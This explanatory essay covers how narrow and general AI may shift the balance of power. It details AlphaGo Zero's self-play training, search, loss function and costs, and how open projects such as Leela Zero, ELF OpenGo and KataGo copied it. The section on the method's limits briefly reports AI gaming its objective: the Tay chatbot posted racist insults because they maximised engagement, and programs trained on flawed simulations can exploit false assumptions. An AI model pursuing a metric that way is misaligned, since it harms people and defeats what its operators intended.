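# Narrow AI, general AI and the balance of power, from AlphaGo Zero to today's general-purpose models

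## What narrow AI, general AI and the balance of power mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that people once thought required human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Since about 2017, governments and scholars have argued over how it will affect the balance of power, the distribution of military and economic strength among states. In 2017 China published a national strategy for leading the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin predicted that whoever led the field would rule the world.

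AI's effect on the balance of power depends largely on the kind of AI. AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind developed in 2017, became the world's strongest player of the board game Go by playing against itself, but it could do nothing else. A state would be in a very different position if it owned a system that could work across many fields and write new algorithms (the procedures a computer follows) for unfamiliar problems.

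*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) is an early academic treatment of the subject. It offers a way to classify AI systems and a theory of how military technology changes the standing of states. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, later worked on emerging capabilities at the US Department of Defense.

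### From narrow to general

Horowitz places AI systems on a continuum. At one end is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, which could beat the best human Go players but had no prospect of doing anything else. At the other end is a superintelligent general AI that could think for itself and devise solutions to a broad class of problems. He puts "transformative AI", which goes beyond a single task but falls short of superintelligence, somewhere between them.

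A narrow AI system is built or trained for one task or a small set of tasks and cannot do others without being rebuilt or retrained. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an introduction for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that such systems are brittle: one that outperforms people at its task may fail abruptly when the setting changes, because it does not understand the wider context.

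A general-purpose model is a present-day model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that does many kinds of task without retraining for each. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, but Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that most describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, instead emphasizes the capacity to follow broad, nonspecific instructions and to design subsidiary algorithms for new problems.

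People dispute whether any present model qualifies as AGI, partly because the standard keeps changing. Horowitz describes how scholars once thought that a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but called it programming once a computer had won. The same happened with Go, and people came to see AlphaGo Zero as just another computer program. A system's effect on the balance of power depends less on whether it is called AGI than on what it can do and who has it.

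A superintelligence is a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Horowitz groups it with general AI at the far end of his continuum, but the two are worth distinguishing. A state with a system that matches skilled people has something like a very large, cheap workforce. Some writers think a state with the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

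Horowitz described a range from narrow to general AI but confined his 2018 analysis to narrow AI. He expected narrow applications to matter most to militaries over the following two decades, and experts at the time could not agree whether AI that outpaced humans was fairly near or hundreds of years off. Surveys he cited found that only half of AI researchers expected a system capable of writing a best-selling book by 2049. General-purpose models arrived well within those two decades. His conclusions about narrow AI cannot be assumed to apply to them, but his method can still be used to analyze them.

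### A general-purpose field of single-purpose systems

Horowitz also calls AI a general-purpose technology in his article about narrow AI. The two descriptions are compatible because "general" means different things in "general-purpose technology" and "general AI", though readers of this literature regularly confuse the two meanings.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, has uses throughout the economy. Narrow AI as a field meets that description even though each narrow system does one thing, just as electricity runs both washing machines and radios. Horowitz's example is image recognition. Software performs much the same task when it tags holiday photographs, identifies products in a shop, or picks out objects in drone video for Project Maven, a US military programme.

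DeepMind's AlphaZero, released in December 2017, used a fairly general method to produce narrow game players. A single algorithm could learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but as CNAS explains, DeepMind had to train a different version for each game, and nothing a version learned in one game carried over to another.

The two senses have different implications for the balance of power. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz links the speed of AI's spread to the breadth of the field. Because so many industries can use AI, companies and universities in many countries work on it, and much of the basic science comes from them rather than from classified military research. No state can easily keep such knowledge to itself. He contrasts this with stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard for radar to detect, has only military uses, and has spread slowly.

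That argument is about how many people are inventing things, not how much a single system could do for its owner, and Horowitz makes an exception for a system that is itself general. He writes that an algorithm would give a first mover "a substantial advantage" if it could write other algorithms, operate in many domains, and learn new skills without losing old ones (a loss known as catastrophic forgetting). In 2018 he had been more doubtful, thinking it unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead to consolidate its lead before others caught up. The comparison with electricity is therefore a reason to expect narrow AI to spread quickly, but it settles very little about general AI. Today's general-purpose models don't fit neatly into either category, since they come from the same commercial field but each has many uses.

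### How technology shifts power

New technology can affect the balance of power directly, by helping a state fight and win wars, or indirectly, by enlarging the economy that pays for its armed forces. Horowitz considers the second indispensable over the medium to long term, and cites the Ottoman Empire and Imperial China as powers that declined when their economic base failed.

The industrial revolution is the largest example of the economic route. According to CNAS (2021), Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing output in 1790, and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six per cent and India less than two per cent. Europe's economic lead became a military one, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land surface.

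Not every general-purpose technology concentrates power in this way. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares successive industrial revolutions and finds that their effects on the balance of power were quite different. The first put Britain decades ahead of everyone else. The second, which brought chemicals and automobiles in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, produced several competing powers and no dominant one. The third, based on microelectronics and computing, helped the United States pull further ahead, partly through stealth and satellite-guided weapons that others took decades to master. Inventing a technology first did not guarantee an advantage either. France invented exploding shells, but Britain and others adopted them faster and used them better.

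The economic route can also be slow. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a study of which technologies deserve a government's special attention, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect AI to take decades to spread effectively if it follows the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. Such technologies spread slowly because they need complementary inventions. Electric power, for example, spread across manufacturing only with the help of the steam turbine, which appeared about a decade after the dynamo.

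### Adoption capacity theory and the aircraft carrier

Horowitz developed adoption capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why some states gain from an innovation that others also know about. Adoption capacity is the money and the ability to reorganise that a military needs to use an innovation. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, the book argues that these two requirements determine how far an innovation spreads and how individual states respond.

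The financial requirement depends on the unit cost of the hardware and whether the technology is commercial or exclusively military. The organisational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts a military. An innovation is hard to absorb if it changes what a military thinks its main job is or threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Costly innovations therefore tend to favour rich and powerful states, but those states often struggle to adopt innovations that demand reorganisation.

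Nuclear weapons are expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation, and on Horowitz's account they traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and everybody else. As knowledge spread and the cost of entry fell, more states could acquire them. Even a rudimentary bomb is valuable, so a state can build up a programme gradually and still benefit from it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a lot of reorganisation.

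To apply the theory to a technology as immature as AI was in 2018, Horowitz breaks it into three questions.

The first concerns the character of war, meaning the dominant way of fighting and winning with the technologies, organisations and political systems of the time. The effect of a weapon can depend on who else has it. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but contributed to the stalemate in the trenches of the First World War when both sides had them, along with barbed wire. For narrow AI, Horowitz expected faster operations and perhaps a return to quantity, with large numbers of cheap, networked robotic systems threatening small numbers of expensive platforms.

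The aircraft carrier best illustrates the next question, which is who can put the technology to use. Britain invented the carrier in 1918 with HMS *Furious*. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier as a way to improve that, with aircraft flying ahead to spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and needed to project force across the Pacific, so they came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield with its own striking power. That use transformed naval warfare, and Britain fell behind.

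Military Strategy Magazine describes US carrier aviation at the start of the Second World War as fragile, with an uncertain doctrine, and credits combat experience and repeated organisational learning with making it the centre of American sea power. It also stresses that the American, Japanese and British navies had faced similar technological opportunities between the wars. The case is therefore good evidence that organisation matters among states with roughly equal access to a technology, but it does not show how much good organisation would help a state with no access.

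Horowitz saw the same kind of resistance in the US armed forces at the time he was writing. Software that sorts drone video threatens nobody's career, but a shift from piloted fighters to swarms of drones would change which jobs carry prestige and lead to command. His example is the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy chose not to develop it into an armed aircraft and instead paid for a refuelling drone to support piloted jets.

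The third question is how fast the technology spreads, a process called diffusion. The speed determines the first-mover advantage, because the benefit of having a technology first lasts only until rivals can match it. Carrier warfare spread very slowly because the ships are expensive, and launching aircraft, recovering them and coordinating with the rest of a fleet is difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been trying for two decades and was only beginning to show real competence. Most countries chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can reduce the advantage without copying the technology.

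### Two ways military AI could spread

An algorithm's costs are distributed differently from a ship's. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes far less, and the finished system is software that others can download or steal. In 2018, Horowitz could not say how this would affect armed forces, so he described two scenarios.

In the first case, military AI grows out of commercial AI. Companies have strong reasons to develop algorithms and imitate one another across borders, and some give their tools away, as Google did when it released TensorFlow to the public in 2015. Militaries everywhere can then draw on similar technology. Horowitz compares this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when many countries took part and no lead lasted long. Advanced militaries would have systems of similar quality and might compete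 on numbers, or on skill in using what everyone has. In the Battle of France in 1940, for example, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better idea of how to combine them.

In the second scenario, the AI that matters comes from military research, or needs computing power that most countries cannot afford. An algorithm that coordinates an entire battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart. Even image recognition needs extra protection in the field, where an enemy will try to jam, deceive or hack it. Rivals would have to steal such systems, as the Soviet Union stole atomic secrets, or work out the principle behind them by observation. Competition would narrow to the leading military powers, which Horowitz said included the United States, China and Russia. The gap between them and everyone else would widen, but the balance among them could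 still change sharply. If China's military developed battle-management algorithms sooner than the United States, or was more willing to rely on them, power in the Asia-Pacific might shift.

Both scenarios can hold at once for different uses. In a later essay, Horowitz expects most military AI to derive from commercial algorithms and give little first-mover advantage, while a smaller number of specialised systems give much more. Ding and Dafoe likewise distinguish uses that build on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance, from complex weapons into which a military must integrate autonomous capabilities.

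The second scenario also combines two causes, secrecy and expense, that need not occur together. A commercial system can be so costly to train that only a few companies can make one, and the states that host those companies may then keep a lead without any classified research. A company can also spend heavily on a model and then release it as an open-weight model, which means that its trained parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run it. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, reports that Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly ranked first among open-weight models on one widely used index in April 2026. That ranking does not measure how far open models trail the best closed ones, but it shows that expensive training and free copying can coexist. Strategists still make different assumptions about whether rivals will find AI breakthroughs easy or hard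 to replicate, as Sullivan and Feldman (2026) point out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Four questions for every case

The theory and the two scenarios reduce to a short set of questions that apply to a Go program as well as to a general-purpose model:

1. What can the system do?
2. What does it cost to make, and what does it cost to copy?
3. How soon do rivals have it?
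4. Does it help its owner make the next advance?

The first covers the effect on war and on the economy. A system may be superhuman at its task without changing the balance of power if the task has little to do with either. The second has two parts because a system that is very expensive to train may cost almost nothing to copy once somebody has the file. For the third, possession has to mean more than having the software. A rival that has copied a program but cannot fit it into its forces has not caught up. An owner with the same problem has not really got ahead either, as the Royal Navy found.

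The fourth question goes beyond adoption capacity theory, which deals with how states take up an innovation that already exists. A system that writes algorithms or speeds up research might design its own successor, which an aircraft carrier cannot do. A rival that copied today's version could then find that the leader already had a newer one and was advancing faster than before. But the copy would speed up the rival's research too. How much the leader gains therefore depends on how long it has the system to itself and how much it can do with it in that time.

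## AlphaGo Zero: how a program taught itself Go and why it could do nothing else

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simple, but no computer can check every possible game. Eric Jang, a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo while on sabbatical, estimated the number of possibilities in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. With roughly 361 possible moves per turn and about 300 turns, a complete tree would have something like 361³⁰⁰ branches. Many branches reach the same position, but even allowing for that, the number is far too large to search.

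DeepMind's original AlphaGo dealt with this by using two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. One network suggested promising moves and the other estimated who was winning, so the program could look ahead along a few good lines and ignore the rest. DeepMind first trained the move network to imitate human experts, then improved it through self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. An early version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Its successor, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

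*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that starts with the rules, plays at random at first, and learns only from games against itself, using no human games. It has one network, while earlier versions had two and needed hand-designed features. The network's only input is the recent history of stones on the board.

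### The training loop

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One, called p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The other, called v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result, where +1 means a certain win for the player about to move and −1 a certain loss. DeepMind set the parameters at random to begin with, so both outputs were meaningless at first. Training then repeated these steps:

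1. The program looks ahead from the current position with a tree search, which explores possible continuations using p and v as a guide. The search produces a new list of move probabilities, called π, which is usually better than p.
2. The program picks a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. The rules of Go determine the winner. Every position in the game now has a result, z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
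4. An optimisation routine adjusts the parameters so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next batch of games.

In practice, the program played training games and adjusted its network at the same time. After every 1,000 adjustments, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network for generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of them.

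### How the search chooses

Each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree the search has built so far. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the resulting v to update the average value of every move that led there.

At each step down the tree, the simulation has to balance moves that look good against moves the search has hardly examined. It takes the move with the highest score:

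score = Q + P·√(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The total visits are the sum of N over all the moves available in the position. The published formula also multiplies the second term by a constant that controls how much the search explores. The following example sets this constant to 1.

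In an invented example, suppose there are only two moves. Move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and 100 visits. Move B has Q = 0.48, P = 0.1 and 3 visits. The total number of visits is 103, and its square root is about 10.1.

- A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10.1 / 101, or about 0.56.
- B scores 0.48 + 0.1 × 10.1 / 4, or about 0.73.

The search therefore tries B, even though A has the better average and the network rated A much higher. Three visits are too few to rule B out. If B's average stayed at 0.48, its score would fall with each visit, and after nine more visits the search would return to A. If further visits raised B's average, the search would keep going back to it.

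After the last simulation, the program converted the visit counts into π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it chose moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, which gave it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that any legal move might be tried.

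Jang describes training as teaching the network to predict what the search would find. Once the network can immediately predict the result of 1,000 simulations, the next 1,000 start from that better guess and improve on it. The search also gives the network a better move to learn from at each turn, even in a lost game. A program that learned only from the final result would have to work out which of about 200 moves decided the game.

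### The loss function

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network gave v = 0.2 for a position and the player to move went on to win, z is 1 and the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The term would be zero if the network had predicted the win with certainty.

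The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. To calculate it, the program multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results, and reverses the sign. The term is smallest when p equals π. For example, if the search gave two moves probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent and the network gave them 50 per cent each, the term would be 0.69. It would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities changed to match the search's.

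In the last term, θ stands for all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, which DeepMind set at 0.0001. The term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The optimisation routine calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats with another batch of positions. During the three-day training run, it did this 700,000 times, with 2,048 positions in each batch.

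It isn't obvious that this should work from a random start, since the first searches only average noise. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a software engineer's analysis of the paper, points out that real information enters the system only when a game finishes. Even random games have winners, and the winner tends to have more stones on the board, so the network probably first learns something like counting stones. The search then favours captures, the network learns to suggest them, and the games become less random. This sequence is the engineer's guess, but it fits the paper's report that after three hours the program was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner.

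Jang adds that the search is not guaranteed to improve on the network. If v is badly wrong about positions near the end of the game, the error spreads back through the tree, and the search may choose worse moves than the network would alone. DeepMind's program resigned games it rated as lost to save computing time, but it played a tenth of its games to the end so that DeepMind could check that it rarely resigned games it could have won.

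### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network about twice as deep, from scratch over 40 days and 29 million games. It rated the program on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means roughly a 75 per cent chance of winning.

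| Program | Elo rating | Hardware in play | Learned from human games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips | Yes |

The 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 in a separate match. When it played without search, choosing the move its network rated highest, its Elo rating was only 3,055. The network alone was therefore slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui, and search added more than 2,000 points.

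To find out whether human games would have helped, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of games from KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days. It was also the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The comparison changes two things at once, because one network copied moves that people had chosen and the other copied moves that a search had chosen. In a second test, AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, also lost to AlphaGo Zero. Master kept some of the older programs' hand-designed features, so it isn't a perfect control either.

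AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying that the result suggested systems based on trial-and-error learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The experiment supports that claim for Go, but whether it holds for other problems depends on how closely they resemble Go.

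### What it cost to train

DeepMind's paper doesn't give the number of machines that played the training games, so outsiders had to estimate it. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes an average game of 211 moves at 0.4 seconds each. At that speed, playing 4.9 million games in three days would have required about 1,595 machines running at once. With four TPUs per machine, that is 6,380 chips, which would have cost about $3.0 million to rent at Google's cloud price of $6.50 per chip per hour. The same method gives $35.4 million for the 40-day run, whose larger network took about twice as long over each move.

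Those figures are probably too high. Modern Descartes makes a similar calculation without multiplying by four, arrives at about 2,000 TPUs, and reports that Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed the number. At the same rental price, the three-day run would have cost a little over $0.9 million, and the 40-day run about $11 million if the same correction applies.

These are all estimates of what an outsider would have paid to repeat the training, including Google's profit on renting out its chips but not researchers' salaries. DeepMind's own costs are harder to work out because Google makes the chips for itself. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) has to estimate what TPUs cost to produce, and treats its figures for models trained on TPUs as less certain than those for models trained on chips with a known price.

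The amount of computation is easier to estimate. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, took in 2012. The estimate is meant to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. In *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, a programmer calculated that his own hardware would need about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games.

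That barrier didn't last, because better methods quickly reduced the computation required. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, reached the same level a year later with an eighth of the computation. Jang says a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough to build a strong Go program.

Running the finished system was always cheap. It needed four TPUs to play at full strength, which would have cost $26 an hour at the 2018 price, and anyone with a copy of the trained network could have used it without repeating the training.

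### What the method relied on

Silver and colleagues write that their approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything. They also list what they had to build into AlphaGo Zero: the exact rules of Go, a way to score any final position, an input format that matched the board, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. People would have to replace all of these for a different game.

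The rules mattered because they gave the program a perfect simulator. It could work out exactly how the board would look after any move the search considered, with very little computation. At 211 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the three-day run involved more than 1.6 trillion simulations. An error in the simulator would have affected everything the network learned from those simulations.

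Few problems outside games can be simulated perfectly. Chelsea Finn, who was using AI to control robot arms at Berkeley, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all of these successes had come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her robots could learn basic physics in a simulator, but it missed the details of how surfaces interact when they touch, so the robots also had to practice tasks such as screwing on a bottle cap with real objects.

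A war is much harder to simulate than a bottle cap. A model of a campaign has to assume how well weapons work, how supplies hold up and when soldiers give in, and a program trained on it could learn to exploit false assumptions. Armies cannot fight millions of real wars to correct them. Smaller parts of war are easier to simulate. The movements of two aircraft follow well-understood physics, which is one reason researchers have been able to train air combat programs in simulation.

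Research varies in the same way. A laboratory experiment may take months, and nobody can run a trillion of them. But in mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer almost immediately. DeepMind later turned some problems of this kind into games for AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, two systems that searched for faster algorithms.

Both players in Go can also see the whole board, whereas commanders rarely know where all the enemy's forces are, and diplomats don't know the least that the other side would accept. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. His work shows that hidden information does not rule out self-play. Libratus, a poker program that he built with Tuomas Sandholm, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in January 2017. But poker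 has fixed rules and a known deck, so a program can calculate how likely each hidden hand is. StarCraft II, a video game in which players fight a war on a map they can only partly see, was still too hard for AI when the Quanta article appeared in early 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at it within about a year, after first learning from human games. Hidden information alone is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed in early 2018.

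A clear winner may be harder to do without. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and the whole training process depends on that result. In most other activities, somebody has to decide what counts as success and express it as a number, and a program may then raise the number in a way nobody wanted. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter. It posted racist insults because they engaged people most, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

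States often have trouble defining success too. A government can win its battles and still not achieve what it went to war for, and people may argue for decades about whether it won. In research, a program can measure whether an experiment worked, but there is no agreed way to score whether the question was worth asking.

Diplomacy poses a further problem for self-play because an agreement can leave both sides better off. In Go, a program that keeps beating strong copies of itself will usually beat weaker opponents too. But a negotiating program that practised only with its own copies would learn what those copies accept, and a foreign government might respond quite differently. Self-play therefore teaches a program less about outcomes that depend heavily on how particular people behave.

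### The recipe and the trained system

The name AlphaGo Zero refers to both a trained system and the method used to train it. The trained system could only play Go, mainly because of how its inputs and outputs were designed rather than how intelligent it was. Its network took in a 19 by 19 grid of stones and returned probabilities for 362 Go moves, plus an estimate of who would win. It could not take in a chess position or a sentence, and it had no output that could express a reply.

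The training method was far more flexible than the program it produced. AlphaZero used nearly the same method to learn Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the few changes from AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero allowed for draws, stopped using the symmetries of the Go board, and updated one network continually without first testing each new version against the previous best. The learning settings were almost identical for all three games.

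In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the finished version won 28 games and drew 72 in a match of 100. In shogi, it overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours and went on to win 90 games, draw 2 and lose 8. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 TPUs generated the training games.

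DeepMind had still started each game's network from random parameters, so one fairly general recipe had produced three narrow systems.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, relied less on known rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out what would follow each move. MuZero learned from experience to predict the consequences that mattered for its decisions and planned with those predictions. This let it learn Atari video games without being given their inner workings, as well as the three board games. It still needed a real game to practise in and a score to aim for, and DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game.

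In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding, reducing energy consumption, and finding new materials. These are plausible candidates because they have physical rules and measurable results. But to reuse the techniques on each problem, researchers would have to turn it into something a program could practise on and then train a new system.

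### What a state would have gained by owning it

A government with the only copy of AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would have owned the strongest Go player in history. It could have used the program to train its professional players and show off its scientists, which might have had some value in countries where Go is popular. But the program would not have helped it find a submarine or run a factory. Skill at Go has almost no effect on military or economic strength, so even permanent sole ownership would barely have changed the balance of power.

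AlphaGo Zero helped to make its own successors, but only within Go. Each network generated the games that trained a better one, and DeepMind used the network from the three-day run to tune the search used in the 40-day run. The learning method stayed the same throughout. DeepMind's researchers devised the changes that led to AlphaZero, and AlphaGo Zero could not have suggested them.

Those researchers and their computers would have been worth much more to a state than the program. DeepMind had published its method, but few organisations had thousands of suitable chips and people who knew how to use them. The chips could also be used for work other than Go. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 was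 an OpenAI language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without being retrained for each task. With different data and a different training method, roughly the amount of computation that had produced a Go player could produce a system with uses across the economy.

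## How AlphaGo Zero was copied, and how China's government responded to AlphaGo

DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper on 18 October 2017 but released neither the code nor the trained network, so anyone who wanted the program had to write it again and repeat the training. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, began the first public attempt on 25 October, when he released Leela Zero, a free program that followed the method in the paper.

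AlphaGo had already affected governments through the publicity around its matches against human champions. Many writers credit those matches with prompting China's national AI plan of July 2017. This kind of influence is separate from copying, because a program can change how a state spends its money even if the state has no use for the program.

### From Leela Zero to KataGo

Pascutto's code contained the rules of Go and the learning method, but he had far less computing power than DeepMind. Volunteers ran the program on their own machines and sent in the games it played against itself, which the project used to train a shared network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, describes this as a community effort to compute the network's weights, or parameters. Leela Zero became superhuman, but its training lasted more than a year.

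Facebook had the necessary computing power. Its researchers began work early in 2018 and released ELF OpenGo, including its trained network, on 2 May. Tian and Zitnick (2018) reported in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that the program won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. It ran on a single graphics chip (GPU) and took 50 seconds per move, while the humans had unlimited time. It also won 198 of 200 games against the previous week's Leela Zero network.

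Facebook could not repeat that first training run, because its researchers had changed the code partway through. They trained a second network from scratch on 2,000 GPUs, as Tian, Ma and colleagues describe in *ELF OpenGo* (2019). It reached superhuman strength after nine days, and the whole run took 16 days and about 20 million games. They rate the final network about 150 Elo points above the first and consider it "arguably comparable" to the AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind trained for three days. Nobody could check this with a match, because DeepMind had not released its network.

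The Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo, which used AlphaGo Zero's design and came with a trained network. PhoenixGo won the 2018 World AI competition, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). Tencent also had a closed program called FineArt, and a Chinese research group built another, Golaxy.

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in February 2019. Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that he trained it on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, starting from random play. KataGo beat Facebook's ELF in 246 of 400 games when both programs had nine seconds per move.

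Much of the saving came from extracting more information from each game. KataGo's network learns to predict who will own each point at the end as well as who will win, so its errors show which region it misjudged. KataGo searches thoroughly on about a quarter of turns, to produce good examples of moves, and quickly on the rest, to finish more games. Wu tested six of his changes by leaving out one at a time in short training runs. Without a given change, training took 1.25 to 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Multiplied together, these factors give a speedup of about nine times, and Wu thinks the short runs understate the changes' full effect.

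| Program | Released | Computing used in training | Strength reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | October 2017 | Volunteers' computers, at least ten times KataGo's total | Superhuman after long training |
| ELF OpenGo, first network | May 2018 | Not published | 14–0 against top professionals, later 20–0 |
| PhoenixGo | 2018 | Not published | Similar to Leela Zero |
| ELF OpenGo, second network | February 2019 | 74 GPU-years | About 150 Elo points above the first |
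| KataGo | February 2019 | 1.4 GPU-years | Beat ELF's second network in about 60 per cent of games |

### How long the lead lasted

If catching up means beating top professionals, DeepMind's lead lasted 196 days, or about six and a half months, from its paper to Facebook's first release. The actual lead was somewhat longer, because DeepMind had the program before it published. The first open program with a good claim to matching the three-day AlphaGo Zero was ELF's second network, which Facebook announced in *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019), 16 months after DeepMind's paper. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, and without a match against it, no one can tell when a copy caught up.

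The cost of training a strong Go program fell sharply over the same period. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, ELF's 74 GPU-years would have cost about $1.9 million and KataGo's 1.4 about $37,000. The lower of the outside estimates for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run was a little over $0.9 million, roughly 25 times KataGo's cost. These comparisons are rough because they mix different chips and rental prices, but the decline is clear. Jang's 2026 estimate of a few thousand dollars for a strong Go program suggests the cost has continued to fall.

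DeepMind's decision to publish explains a good part of this. The paper described the network, the search and the training loop in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild them, but it left out several settings, such as the constant that controls how widely the search explores. Tian and colleagues had to choose these themselves, and they ran experiments to see which ones mattered.

Copiers also didn't need DeepMind's data. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* identifies access to hundreds of thousands of games by strong players as a major roadblock to reproducing the original AlphaGo. Self-play removed that obstacle. Copiers didn't need Google's chips either, since ELF ran on GPUs that anyone could buy.

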